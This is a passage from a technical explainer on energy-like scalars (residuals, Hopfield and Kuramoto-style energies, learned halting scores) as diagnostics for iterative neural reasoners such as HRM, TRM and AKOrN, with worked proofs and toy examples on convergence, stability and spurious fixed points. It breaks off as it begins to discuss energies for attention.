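# Energy-like scalars as diagnostics of iterative neural reasoning

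## Repeated latent updates and the numbers used to monitor them

Most neural networks pass an input once through a fixed stack of layers and read the answer from the last one. Iterative networks keep an internal state, apply the same layers to it repeatedly, and read an answer from the state when they stop. Researchers have built them for Sudoku, mazes and, on a much larger scale, ordinary text. The intermediate states are long arrays of numbers with no evident meaning, so people who study them often reduce each state to a single number and plot how it changes over the updates. This number may be an energy in a form borrowed from physics, or simply the size of the latest change. "Energy-like scalar" is the term for any such number that people read as a sign of settling or order. How reliably a falling curve indicates that the network is approaching its answer depends on how the number is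 calculated and what researchers have shown about it.

### The update equation

Let x stand for the input, say an unfinished Sudoku, and z(k) for the latent state after k updates: the vector, or set of vectors, that the network carries from one update to the next. One round of the computation is

z(k+1) = f(z(k); x)

where f, the update map, is a short stack of trained layers whose weights stay the same in every round. A decoder then turns a state into an answer. For Sudoku the state holds one vector per cell, the decoder gives every digit a score in every cell, and the highest score wins. An observer can also decode early, so a run yields a string of provisional answers as well as a final one. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, survey such designs for language and break them into the same parts: a step that sets the starting state, a shared core, and a readout.

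In most of the systems below, the puzzle x enters at every update, not only at the start. If x entered only through the starting state, and repeated updates drew every starting state to the same final state, the network would end in that state for every puzzle. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) therefore treats f as a solver that has access to the problem data at each step.

Every round uses the same weights, so the architecture does not fix the number of rounds. A user can stop early on an easy input or run the network for more rounds than it was trained with. Huang and colleagues trained with at most 16 rounds and ran the trained networks for up to 1,024. They also ran the same puzzle from many random starting states, which produces many candidate answers. Much of the practical interest in energy-like scalars comes from the need to decide when to stop and which run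 to keep without knowing the right answer.

The definition of a round is partly a convention. In the Sudoku model of Huang and colleagues, a round contains 21 passes through a two-layer block, or 42 layer applications. The change across a whole round differs from the change across one pass, so comparing papers requires checking which of the two each paper plots.

### The systems

Small networks that solve puzzles in this way are called recursive reasoners. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best known, HRM. It has 27 million parameters and two coupled modules built from Transformer layers, the attention-based layers of today's language models. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed, and then the slow module updates once. After a few such cycles, the decoder reads the answer from the slow state. A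 small extra output scores the options "halt" and "continue".

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has at most 7 million parameters. TRM carries forward a running answer and a scratch vector, which together form z in the update equation. It refines the scratch vector six times, revises the answer once, and repeats the whole procedure for up to 16 improvement steps.

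Treating z as one object loses little, even for HRM. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, represent HRM with a single state and a single map. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several analyses that question whether the two-level structure matters.

Looped language models apply one block of layers several times before emitting a token. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues present in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has two layers that embed the text, four that loop, and two that decode. With 32 rounds of the loop, the model is effectively 132 layers deep. Its state starts as random noise, and its training used a random number of rounds so that the model could work at many depths. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) groups Huginn with Ouro, another model trained as a loop from the start, and distinguishes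 both from looped models that researchers convert from existing ones. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts OLMo-2, an open one-billion-parameter model, in this way.

In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (AKOrN), Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) started from the Kuramoto model, which describes how coupled oscillators synchronize, and made each neuron a unit vector that rotates on a sphere. Each update combines the vector's own tendency to rotate with a pull from the input and pulls from the other vectors, then rescales the vector to length one. An attention layer can set the strengths of the pulls between vectors, and *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) presents that version alongside TRM in latent-state notation. Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) also use a variant of AKOrN in their bracket-matching model in *Exploration of Fast-Slow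 Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*.

### The puzzles

Wang and colleagues assembled Sudoku-Extreme from existing easy collections and from puzzles that enthusiasts regard as exceptionally hard. They measured difficulty by how often a solver program has to guess and backtrack. Sudoku-Extreme averages 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent handmade collection. Models train on 1,000 puzzles and reshuffled copies of them, and an answer counts only if every cell matches the unique solution. Miyato and colleagues tested AKOrN on older Sudoku sets, training on boards with 31 to 42 given digits and testing on boards with as few as 17, so Sudoku scores for AKOrN and TRM come from different tests.

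Maze-Hard, also from Wang and colleagues, asks for the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze and includes only mazes where that route is longer than 110. Some of these mazes have several shortest routes, so a cell-by-cell comparison with a reference solution would penalize a path that is just as short. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore prefers Maze-Unique, where each maze has only one shortest route. Uniqueness also matters for diagnostics, because without it the comparison would record a run that settled on another shortest route as having settled on a mistake.

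### Where repeated updates can lead

A single number is enough to show the kinds of behaviour that iteration allows. Drop x, let z be one number, and take the map

f(z) = az − z³

with the constant a in the role of the trained weights.

With a = 1.5 and a starting state of 0.1, successive updates give 0.149, 0.220, 0.320, 0.447, 0.581, 0.675, 0.705 and 0.707. The state then stays at 0.707, which is a fixed point, a state that f leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, because nearby starting points end up there as well. Starting at −0.1 produces the same sequence with minus signs, so −0.707 is a second attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. Here small positive numbers lie in the basin of 0.707 and small negative numbers lie in the basin of −0.707. Zero is also a fixed point, but it does not attract nearby states, because the slope of f there is 1.5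 and each update multiplies a small deviation by about that factor. A fixed point attracts nearby states if the slope there is between −1 and 1. In a network with thousands of dimensions, the equivalent test is whether the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of f's matrix of partial derivatives, is below 1 at the fixed point.

If a decoder maps positive states to answer A and negative states to answer B, and A is correct, then −0.707 is a spurious fixed point. It is as stable as the correct fixed point but decodes to the wrong answer.

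At a = 2.2, the same start leads to a state that alternates forever between 0.801 and 1.248. This is a limit cycle, a repeating loop that draws in nearby states. There is still a fixed point between the two values, at 1.095, but the update has a slope of −1.4 there, so nearby states move away from it. At a = 3 the motion becomes chaotic, which means that it stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating pattern, and magnifies tiny differences. Two runs that start at 0.1 and 0.1001 reach 1.10 and −0.78 after ten updates, and the decoder gives them opposite answers.

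Huang and colleagues use "attractor" broadly, to include cycles and other small sets of states as well as fixed points, because a finite run may only come near a fixed point or may keep moving within a small region. Exact fixed points are useful to designers because they can reduce the memory needed for training. Training a long loop normally requires storing every intermediate state to work out how each weight affected the result, but at a fixed point one can differentiate the equation z = f(z; x) directly and discard the earlier states. Wang and colleagues justify HRM's memory-saving training method in this way. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that nothing guarantees that HRM reaches a fixed point, and trains TRM through a full recursion instead.

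### Four families of scalar

The numbers that take the least computation come from the update itself. The residual is the size of the change that one update makes, ‖f(z; x) − z‖, often divided by ‖z‖ so that large states do not have large residuals just because of their size. In the toy map with a = 1.5, the residuals in the run from 0.1 climb from 0.049 to 0.134 before they drop to 0.002, so a rising residual does not necessarily indicate a problem. Computing the residual takes one subtraction while a run continues, but at the last state it also takes one more update.

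The step size, ‖z(k+1) − z(k)‖, equals the residual when the network simply applies f. Huang and colleagues instead shorten each training step by 5 percent and add a little random noise, so the steps stay above zero even at an exact fixed point. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new context by design, which can make the fast state's residual jump. Geiping and colleagues test a stopping rule based on the change between successive output distributions, which requires running the decoder every round.

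An energy is a function of the state, with no reference to the next one. For the toy map, take

V(z) = −(a − 1)z²/2 + z⁴/4

The update f(z) = z − V′(z) is then exactly a downhill step on V. With a = 1.5 and a start between −0.9 and 0.9, one can prove that V never rises, so V is a Lyapunov function, a kind of function that Hopfield networks made famous in neural computing. With a = 2.2, the formula has the same form, but V can rise. The steps overshoot the minimum, and V oscillates forever between −0.282 and −0.328. A pseudo-energy is a scalar that has the form of an energy but has not been proved to decrease under the model's updates.

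For a set of unit vectors zᵢ, the corresponding formula in AKOrN is

E(z) = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ zᵢ·zⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ·zᵢ

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the pull between vectors i and j, and cᵢ is the pull from the input. E is low when vectors with positive couplings point the same way and each vector points along its input. (Miyato and colleagues allow J to be a matrix for each pair; the version with plain numbers is easier to read.) They show that the updates lower E when the couplings satisfy certain symmetry conditions. When attention supplies the couplings, J changes along with the state, and they write that it is "unclear" whether E is still a proper energy. Takashiro and colleagues use a formula of this kind for their own model, call it a pseudo-energy, and bring it in to help visualise the latent state. In either role the sum runs over all pairs of vectors, which is comparable to the work an attention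 layer already does. A proved energy has a further price, which falls on the designer, who has to restrict the weights.

Learned scores come from a small output layer that reads the latent state. TRM's halting score is a single number, and training raises it when the decoded answer is correct and lowers it otherwise. HRM's halt score has the same target, but HRM also learns a value for continuing, which Jolicoeur-Martineau points out requires a second forward pass in training. Both models need the correct answers only during training. Ouro learns a probability of exit at each round without using correctness as the target and, as Le and colleagues describe, uses those probabilities to weight its prediction losses.

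| Family | Computed from | Cost during a run | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual and step size | Two successive states | One subtraction; one extra update at the final state | No |
| Proved energy | The state, with couplings that obey the conditions of a proof | For AKOrN's formula, a sum over all pairs of vectors | No |
| Pseudo-energy | The state, with couplings that need not obey them | The same sum | No |
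| Learned score | The state, through a trained output layer | One small layer | In training only |

Some models fit more than one category in the table. Their updates descend a scalar that training has made low for correct answers, so the scalar falls by design, and its relation to correctness is learned from labelled examples.

### Four questions about a run

The residual shows whether the state has stopped moving, but only locally. In the toy map with a = 1.5, the residual is 0.0005 at z = 0.001, lower than at 0.705, yet later updates carry the state from 0.001 to a distant attractor. Huang and colleagues give the missing condition. If f multiplies distances near a fixed point by at most L, with L below 1, then the state's distance from the fixed point is at most the residual divided by 1 − L. Between 0.65 and 0.75 the toy map has L of about 0.23, so the residual of 0.030 at 0.675 means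 the fixed point is at most 0.039 away. The true distance is 0.032. Near zero the map stretches distances, so the bound does not apply.

A formula like E measures whether the state is organised, which is separate from whether it has stopped changing. If a group of AKOrN vectors have synchronised and rotate together with no pull from the input, the dot products between them stay constant, so E is flat and low while the residual never reaches zero. A state can also stop changing while it is still poorly organised.

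Neither property guarantees a correct answer. In the toy map, the runs from 0.1 and −0.1 have identical residuals and identical values of V at every update, but one of them ends on the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues can infer a correct answer from a small residual only by assuming that the nearby fixed point decodes correctly, with enough margin that small deviations do not change any part of the output. Near a spurious attractor, they write, low residual "still certifies convergence, not correctness". A halting score trained on correctness estimates more directly whether the answer is right, but it is learned from the training puzzles and can be wrong on new ones.

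The hardest question is whether the scalar describes how the network computes. V does describe the toy map, since each update is a step down its slope. But −|z| also falls at every update of the run from 0.1, so a plot of that run alone gives no reason to prefer V. A run from 0.9 distinguishes them, because the next state is 0.621, where V is lower but −|z| is higher. Nobody has a simple update rule for a trained network as we do for the toy map, so a scalar that falls throughout ordinary runs may describe the network's computation, as V does for the toy map, or may only happen to fall on those runs, as −|z| does.

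## Proofs: when an energy must fall, and what its fall guarantees

A proof that a scalar falls covers every run that starts in some region, including runs nobody has tried, while a plot covers only the runs it shows. Such proofs exist for several kinds of network, and each depends on conditions on the weights and the timing of updates. Trained networks often break these conditions, so it helps to see which step of the proof needs each one.

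### Lyapunov's condition and LaSalle's principle

Hold the input x fixed and write f(z) for the update. A continuous scalar V meets the condition named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov on a region G if

V(f(z)) ≤ V(z) for every z in G.

For a system that moves continuously in time, the condition is dV/dt ≤ 0 along every trajectory. If V also has a lower bound, its values along a run must converge, because they never rise. The state itself may not converge. For example, if the update is f(z) = z + 1 and V(z) = e^(−z), V falls towards zero at every update while z grows without bound.

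If V is lowest at a fixed point z* and falls at every update from any other nearby state, then z* is asymptotically stable, which means that runs starting near it stay near it and converge to it. Many useful scalars don't meet this stricter condition because they stay constant at some updates that still change the state. Joseph LaSalle developed his invariance principle for such cases, and it identifies where a run can end up. Mei and Bullo (2017), in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, prove the version for step-by-step updates, which they found missing from most textbooks.

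Suppose f and V are continuous, V never rises on G, and a run stays bounded and within G. Let S be the set of states from which one update leaves V unchanged. Let M be the largest part of S that f maps exactly onto itself, so a run starting in M never leaves it. Then the run approaches M, and V approaches a value c along the run.

The proof uses the run's limit points, which are states that it approaches arbitrarily closely infinitely often. They exist because the run is bounded. V converges to c along the run, so by continuity V equals c at every limit point. Applying f to a limit point gives another limit point, where V is again c. So an update from a limit point leaves V unchanged, which means every limit point is in S. Since f maps the set of limit points onto itself, they are also in M.

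For the toy map f(z) = 1.5z − z³ and its energy V, with starting points between −0.9 and 0.9, S contains only the three fixed points −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Mei and Bullo also prove that the limit points of a bounded run cannot split into two separate closed sets, each of which f maps onto itself, so each run converges to just one of the three. The principle does not determine which one, or how long convergence takes. At z = 0.001, one update lowers V by about three ten-millionths, so a plot of V would look flat even though V still has to fall to −0.0625.

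A rising scalar can also be used to prove instability. By a theorem in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018), a fixed point is unstable if some function is zero there and, arbitrarily near it, there are states where the function is positive and grows at each update. For the toy map, z² meets these conditions at the fixed point zero, since every update from a small non-zero state increases it.

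### Hopfield's energy

The physicist John Hopfield brought this kind of argument into neural computing as a theory of memory. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network of on-off neurons that connect back to one another. The neurons update one at a time, at random moments. Each adds up the signals that reach it and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold, or off otherwise. Memories are stable states of the network. If the network starts from a damaged or partial memory, the updates should carry it to the complete one.

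The algebra is simplest when a neuron's state is 1 or −1, the convention that Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, follow. Let sᵢ be the state of neuron i, wᵢⱼ the weight of the connection to i from j, and bᵢ a constant input. Neuron i receives

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + bᵢ, with wᵢᵢ = 0,

and takes the sign of hᵢ as its new state, or keeps its old state if hᵢ is zero. The energy is

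E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢ sᵢ.

Suppose that only neuron i changes. Each pair that includes i occurs twice in the double sum, once with wᵢⱼ and once with wⱼᵢ. If these two weights are equal, the halves add up to one full term, and everything in E that involves sᵢ comes to −sᵢhᵢ. The sum hᵢ does not itself contain sᵢ, so a change of Δsᵢ gives

ΔE = −hᵢ Δsᵢ.

A neuron switches only if its state and hᵢ have opposite signs. Then Δsᵢ is 2 or −2, with the same sign as hᵢ, so E falls by 2|hᵢ|. The network cannot return to an earlier state, because E was higher there, and N neurons have only 2ᴺ states, so the switching must stop. It stops at a state where no single switch would lower E.

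The argument uses symmetric weights to combine the two halves, the absence of self-connections to keep sᵢ out of hᵢ, and one-at-a-time updates to keep the other neurons' states fixed. Rojas (1996), in *The Hopfield Model*, gives an example of two neurons that cycle when the weights are not symmetric. With w₁₂ = −1 and w₂₁ = 1, the first neuron takes the opposite of the second neuron's state and the second copies the first. Even with one neuron updating at a time, the network moves from (1, −1) to (1, 1), then (−1, 1), then (−1, −1), then back to the start. The two weights cancel in the double sum, so E stays at zero throughout.

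Hopfield also tried larger networks without symmetry, with 30 neurons and each weight drawn at random between −1 and 1. Most runs still reached a stable state, and 50 runs with the same weights would all finish in one of two or three end states. Occasionally a run entered a short cycle or wandered chaotically within a small region. He explained this mostly stable behaviour by splitting ΔE into two terms. One is always negative, as in the proof. The other averages zero when wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ are independent random numbers, so it acts like thermal noise added to the descent. Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so this explanation may not apply to them.

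Even where the proof holds, it guarantees only a local minimum of E. When Hopfield stored five random memories in 30 neurons with symmetric weights and started from random states, about 85 percent of runs ended in one of the stored memories or its mirror image, which the storage rule also makes stable. About 10 percent ended in spurious fixed points, stable states "of no obvious meaning", and the rest stopped very near a stored memory. In all of these runs, including those that ended in spurious fixed points, E fell every time a neuron switched.

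### Continuous states

In his second paper, Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, replaced the on-off switch with a smooth output sᵢ = g(uᵢ), where g is an increasing S-shaped curve and uᵢ is the neuron's internal voltage. With the electrical constants set to 1, the voltage follows

duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + bᵢ.

The energy needs one more term, Σᵢ ∫ g⁻¹(v) dv, with each integral running from 0 to sᵢ. Differentiating with symmetric weights gives

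dE/dt = −Σᵢ g′(uᵢ) (duᵢ/dt)²,

which is never positive, because g slopes upwards. E stops falling only when every neuron has stopped. All the neurons change at once in this model and the proof survives, because at each instant they change by infinitesimal amounts.

Hopfield's example of two neurons with a mutual weight of 1 includes a contour map of E with the paths of the state drawn over it. The paths cross the contours at various angles, whereas steepest descent would cross them all at 90 degrees. E falls along every path, but it doesn't determine the direction of motion. Recovering the motion also requires the curve g.

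Cohen and Grossberg (1983) had already proved a more general result for networks whose units compete. Their systems have the form

duᵢ/dt = aᵢ(uᵢ) [ bᵢ(uᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖ dₖ(uₖ) ],

where aᵢ is a positive rate, bᵢ is the unit's response to its own activity, and cᵢₖdₖ is the inhibition that reaches unit i from unit k. If cᵢₖ = cₖᵢ, then

V = −Σᵢ ∫ bᵢ(v) dᵢ′(v) dv + ½ Σⱼₖ cⱼₖ dⱼ(uⱼ) dₖ(uₖ)

changes at the rate −Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ′ [bᵢ − Σₖ cᵢₖ dₖ]². This is never positive as long as each dᵢ never decreases. The same form covers models from population biology and the evolution of macromolecules as well as neural circuits. Inhibition often starts only above a threshold, and below it dᵢ′ is zero. V can then stay level while a unit's activity still changes, which is why Cohen and Grossberg go on to use LaSalle's principle, and why they need further argument to show that the set M contains only equilibria.

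The two papers differ on how much a small departure from symmetry matters. On what he calls a pragmatic view, Hopfield expects approximate symmetry to be enough, and he cites his simulations. Cohen and Grossberg give a counterexample with three competing units:

du₁/dt = u₁ (1 − u₁ − αu₂ − βu₃),

with the same equation for the other two units after rotating the labels. If β is above 1, α is below 1 and their sum exceeds 2, almost every run with positive activities oscillates forever. The values α = 0.95 and β = 1.06 satisfy this, and one can choose values as near to 1 as one likes, which brings the table of coefficients as near to symmetric as one likes. The simulations show that asymmetric networks often settle. The counterexample shows that no margin of near-symmetry guarantees it for the whole class. Slow feedback can also produce lasting oscillations in systems of this kind, even when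 the coefficients are exactly symmetric.

### When all units jump at once

Recursive reasoners revise every cell of a puzzle in the same pass, in steps of finite size. The closest classical case is a Hopfield network whose neurons all update at once, and the proof that energy must fall does not cover such a network.

Two neurons are enough to show why. Give them a mutual weight of 1 and no other input, so that each copies the other and E = −s₁s₂. Start at (1, −1), where E is 1. If the first neuron updates alone, the state becomes (−1, −1), E drops to −1, and nothing changes again. If both update together, the state becomes (−1, 1), then (1, −1), and so on forever, with E fixed at 1. In general, a simultaneous change gives

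ΔE = −Σᵢ hᵢ Δsᵢ − ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ Δsᵢ Δsⱼ.

The first sum, from Hopfield's proof, contributes −4 here, and the second, which comes from neurons changing together, contributes +4.

E never rises from any of this network's four states, so it still meets Lyapunov's condition, but LaSalle's set M includes the flip-flop as well as the two fixed points. A small change to the network can break the condition too. With a mutual weight of −1 and a constant input of −0.2 to each neuron, simultaneous updates take the state from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and back, and E alternates between 0.6 and 1.4.

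The behaviour is still quite limited. According to *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (1990), simultaneous updates with symmetric weights always lead to a fixed point or a cycle of length two, and with antisymmetric weights (wᵢⱼ = −wⱼᵢ) they lead to a cycle of length four. A different scalar explains the cycles of length two. Instead of one state it uses two successive states, s and the next state s⁺:

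L = −Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ⁺ sⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢ (sᵢ⁺ + sᵢ).

One update later, with s⁺⁺ as the state after s⁺, symmetry gives

ΔL = −Σᵢ (sᵢ⁺⁺ − sᵢ) hᵢ⁺,

where hᵢ⁺ is the signal that neuron i receives in state s⁺. Since sᵢ⁺⁺ is the sign of hᵢ⁺, no term in ΔL can be positive. Leaving aside ties where hᵢ⁺ is zero, L falls until the state after next is always the same as the present one. That describes a fixed point or a two-step cycle. In the flip-flop, L is −2, its lowest possible value, while E sits at its highest.

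*Dynamics of Discrete Time, Continuous State Hopfield Networks* (Koiran, 1994) extends the result from two-valued neurons to neurons with continuous states. It proves that, under mild conditions, these networks reach a fixed point when neurons update in sequence, and a fixed point or a two-step cycle when they update in parallel.

### The Kuramoto energy

In the original Kuramoto model, the source of AKOrN's energy, each oscillator has only an angle θᵢ, which changes according to

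dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

The natural frequency ωᵢ is the speed at which oscillator i would rotate on its own. A positive Jᵢⱼ pulls it towards oscillator j, and a negative one pushes it away.

The version that Miyato and colleagues use replaces each angle with a unit vector zᵢ in N dimensions:

dzᵢ/dt = Ωᵢzᵢ + Proj(yᵢ), where yᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ zⱼ.

Ωᵢ is an antisymmetric matrix, which produces a rotation. The vector yᵢ is the total pull from the input cᵢ and from the other oscillators. Proj removes the part of that pull which points along zᵢ, so Proj(yᵢ) = yᵢ − (yᵢ·zᵢ)zᵢ, because moving along zᵢ would only change its length. The energy, now with a matrix Jᵢⱼ for each pair, is

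E = −½ Σᵢⱼ zᵢᵀ Jᵢⱼ zⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢᵀ zᵢ.

Their proof assumes that each Jᵢⱼ acts as a plain number, that Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, that all oscillators share the same rotation Ω, and that Ωcᵢ = 0. As in Hopfield's network, the symmetry of J combines the two halves of the double sum, and

dE/dt = −Σᵢ yᵢ · dzᵢ/dt = −Σᵢ yᵢ · Ωzᵢ − Σᵢ yᵢ · Proj(yᵢ).

The first sum on the right comes from the rotation, and it vanishes because its input and coupling contributions are both zero. The input term cᵢ·Ωzᵢ equals −(Ωcᵢ)·zᵢ, which is zero by assumption. Swapping i and j changes the sign of the coupling term Jᵢⱼ zⱼ·Ωzᵢ, because Ω is antisymmetric and J is symmetric, so the coupling terms cancel in pairs. Geometrically, applying the same rotation to all the vectors does not change the angles between them.

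What remains is the pull. Because zᵢ has length one, yᵢ·Proj(yᵢ) equals the squared length of Proj(yᵢ), so

dE/dt = −Σᵢ ‖Proj(yᵢ)‖² ≤ 0.

E is therefore a Lyapunov function, and it stops falling only when the pull on each vector points exactly along or against that vector. The rotation can continue after that.

The condition Ωcᵢ = 0 is restrictive. In two dimensions, every non-zero rotation moves every non-zero vector, so the input and the rotation cannot both be non-zero. In four dimensions, a rotation can turn two of the directions and leave the other two fixed, and the input can lie in the fixed plane.

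Miyato and colleagues also give a more general condition for matrix couplings. Let J be the large symmetric matrix containing all the Jᵢⱼ, and Ω the large antisymmetric matrix containing all the Ωᵢ, with Ωᵢcᵢ = 0 as before. The energy cannot rise if JΩ − ΩJ is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of JΩ − ΩJ always add up to zero, so if none is negative, all are zero. The condition therefore reduces to JΩ = ΩJ, which means that coupling and then rotating must give the same result as rotating and then coupling. Training J and Ω without constraints does not enforce this equation. The AKOrN models that Miyato and colleagues train for their main experiments do not impose the symmetry conditions, and those with attention-based couplings depart even further from the proof's assumptions.

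### Two oscillators

Two oscillators in the plane, with no input, are enough to test each condition. Let p = θ₂ − θ₁ be the angle between them. Subtracting one Kuramoto equation from the other gives

dp/dt = (ω₂ − ω₁) − (J₁₂ + J₂₁) sin p,

and the energy formula becomes

E = −½ (J₁₂ + J₂₁) cos p.

When both couplings equal 1 and the frequencies are equal, every condition in the proof holds, with E = −cos p and dp/dt = −2 sin p. If p starts at 90 degrees, E starts at 0 and falls toward −1 as p shrinks toward 0, following E = −tanh 2t exactly. If the shared frequency is not zero, both oscillators keep rotating at that speed forever, so each zᵢ keeps changing even after E has settled near −1.

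If the second oscillator runs faster than the first by 1, the condition that they share a rotation no longer holds. The angle between them obeys dp/dt = 1 − 2 sin p, which is zero when sin p = ½. When the pair starts aligned, at p = 0, the faster oscillator pulls ahead until the coupling offsets its extra speed at 30 degrees, and the pair then rotates with that angle fixed. E rises from −1 to −0.866 as the system settles into this stable pattern. When the same system starts at 90 degrees, it also ends at 30, but E falls from 0 to −0.866. Whether E rises or falls depends only on the starting angle.

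The scalar U = −2 cos p − p falls in both runs. p moves exactly downhill on U, and from p = 0 to 30 degrees (0.524 radians), U drops from −2 to −2.256. Runs like these really do settle, and the problem is the choice of E. But U is not a function of the state alone, because it treats p as a number on a line. When p increases by a full turn, the oscillators return to the same relative position, but U is lower by 2π.

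That difference matters when the frequency gap is 3. Then dp/dt = 3 − 2 sin p, which is never less than 1, so the oscillators never lock. The faster one laps the slower one about every 2.8 units of time, and E swings between −1 and 1 throughout the run. With couplings of 1, locking is possible only if the gap is at most 2.

In the final example, the frequencies are zero, J₁₂ = 1 and J₂₁ = −1. The first oscillator turns towards the second, and the second turns away from the first at the same speed. If they start 90 degrees apart, they stay 90 degrees apart and rotate round the circle forever. E depends only on the symmetric part of the couplings, which is zero here because J₁₂ and J₂₁ cancel, so E is zero at every moment from every start. This is the continuous counterpart of Rojas's two neurons.

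### Steps of finite size

The proof by Miyato and colleagues treats time as continuous, but the network updates in discrete steps. At each step, it adds γ times the rate of change to each vector and then rescales the vector to length one. The step size γ is learned during training.

For two oscillators with couplings of 1 and no rotation of their own, such a step turns each vector towards the other by an angle of arctan(γ sin p), so the angle between them becomes

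p − 2 arctan(γ sin p).

If γ is small, p shrinks and E falls, as in continuous time, but if γ is large, the two vectors swing past each other. Trigonometry shows that, for any p between 0 and 180 degrees, E falls in one step exactly when γ cos p is less than 1. This always holds when γ is at most 1, but when γ is above 1 it fails whenever the oscillators are already close together.

With γ = 2 and the pair starting only 10 degrees apart, the angle is −28 degrees after one step, then 59, then −61, and it ends up alternating between 60 and −60. E rises from −0.985 to −0.880, −0.520 and −0.490, then settles at −0.5. The couplings are symmetric and the frequencies are equal, so every condition of the continuous proof holds, but nearby states still move away from the aligned state. As in the simultaneous Hopfield network, the run ends in a two-step cycle with constant energy.

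The same general rule explains this example and the overshooting toy map with a = 2.2. A step of size γ down the slope of an energy is guaranteed to lower it if γ times the greatest curvature along the step is below 2. For the two oscillators, the greatest curvature is 2, so the guarantee holds for γ below 1. More or stronger couplings increase the possible curvature and so reduce the safe step size. Extending the proof to a trained network would require checking the symmetry conditions and checking that the learned γ is small enough for the learned J.

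### Many functions fall on the same run

If all the conditions hold and E provably falls, then so does every increasing function of E, such as e^E or E³. These functions all give the same ordering of states, but their curves have different shapes, so a bend in an energy trace can come from the choice of scale. In the run of two oscillators from 90 degrees, E = −tanh 2t completes 96 percent of its fall by t = 1 and looks flat soon afterwards. On the same run, ln tan(p/2), which is an increasing function of E, equals −2t, a straight line with no plateau.

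Two functions that both fall under the same update can rank states differently. If each update halves both coordinates of z, then z₁² + z₂² and z₁² + 100z₂² both fall. But (5, 0) has a higher value than (0, 1) under the first function and a lower value under the second.

Converse Lyapunov theorems go further and start from the behaviour of a system instead of its equations. If a fixed point z* is asymptotically stable, a Lyapunov function exists for it, whatever f looks like inside. When runs approach z* at a geometric rate, the construction takes one line. Write z(k) for the state after k updates from z and add up the squared distances along the whole run:

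W(z) = Σₖ ‖z(k) − z*‖², for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Starting one update later removes the first term of the sum, so W(f(z)) = W(z) − ‖z − z*‖², and W falls at every state except z*. If the states converge more slowly, the sum may be infinite. José Luis Massera showed in 1949 how to replace the squared distance with a function that shrinks fast enough to keep such totals finite.

In the toy map with a = 1.5, W for the run from 0.1 starts at 1.15 and falls to 0.78, 0.47 and 0.23 over the first three updates. The run from −0.1 goes to the spurious fixed point at −0.707, and W computed from its distances to that point takes exactly the same values. Computing W requires knowing where the run will end, so it can't be used to monitor a run in progress. But W exists for every stable fixed point of every network, whether or not that point is the right answer. Saying only that some energy falls as a network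 settles therefore adds nothing to saying that it settles.

Charles Conley proved that every continuous flow on a compact (closed and bounded) space, even one that never settles, has a complete Lyapunov function. This function stays constant on each connected piece of the recurrent motion and falls everywhere else. A state counts as recurrent if a run could return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. A similar result holds for discrete updates. AKOrN's unit vectors lie on spheres, which are compact, so the theorem applies to them when the couplings and inputs are fixed, whether or not J is symmetric.

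With a frequency gap of 1, the angle p has a stable equilibrium at 30 degrees and an unstable one at 150 degrees. A complete Lyapunov function on the circle of angles is highest at 150 degrees and falls in both directions towards 30 degrees. Any function with this shape qualifies, so there are infinitely many, but −cos p is not one of them. With a gap of 3, every angle recurs, and only constant functions satisfy the theorem.

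Showing that a particular formula such as E falls is more informative than showing that some falling function exists, because E could have failed to fall. But different systems can share the same formula and the same fall. For example, two oscillators with equal frequencies and couplings J₁₂ = 2 and J₂₁ = 0 have energy −cos p, and the angle p between them obeys dp/dt = −2 sin p. Setting both couplings to 1 gives the same equations, so the two systems produce exactly the same energy trace from any given starting angle. Yet each oscillator adjusts to the other when both couplings are 1, while only the first adjusts when they are 2 and 0. Turning the first oscillator by hand would distinguish the systems, because the second would respond only if both couplings were 1.

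## Energies for attention, and where learned models depart from them

The proofs for Hopfield networks and Kuramoto oscillators assume couplings that stay fixed throughout a run. Attention, which HRM, Huginn and the Sudoku version of AKOrN all use, recomputes its couplings from the state at every update. Several groups have found energies for attention, but each had to restrict the layer, and most networks that solve puzzles well do not meet these restrictions.

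### Attention as a pull between tokens

An attention layer works on a set of vectors called tokens. In a Sudoku network, each cell has one. The layer multiplies token zᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q zᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K zᵢ and a value W_V zᵢ. It compares the query of token i with every key and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(β qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(β qᵢ·kₘ)

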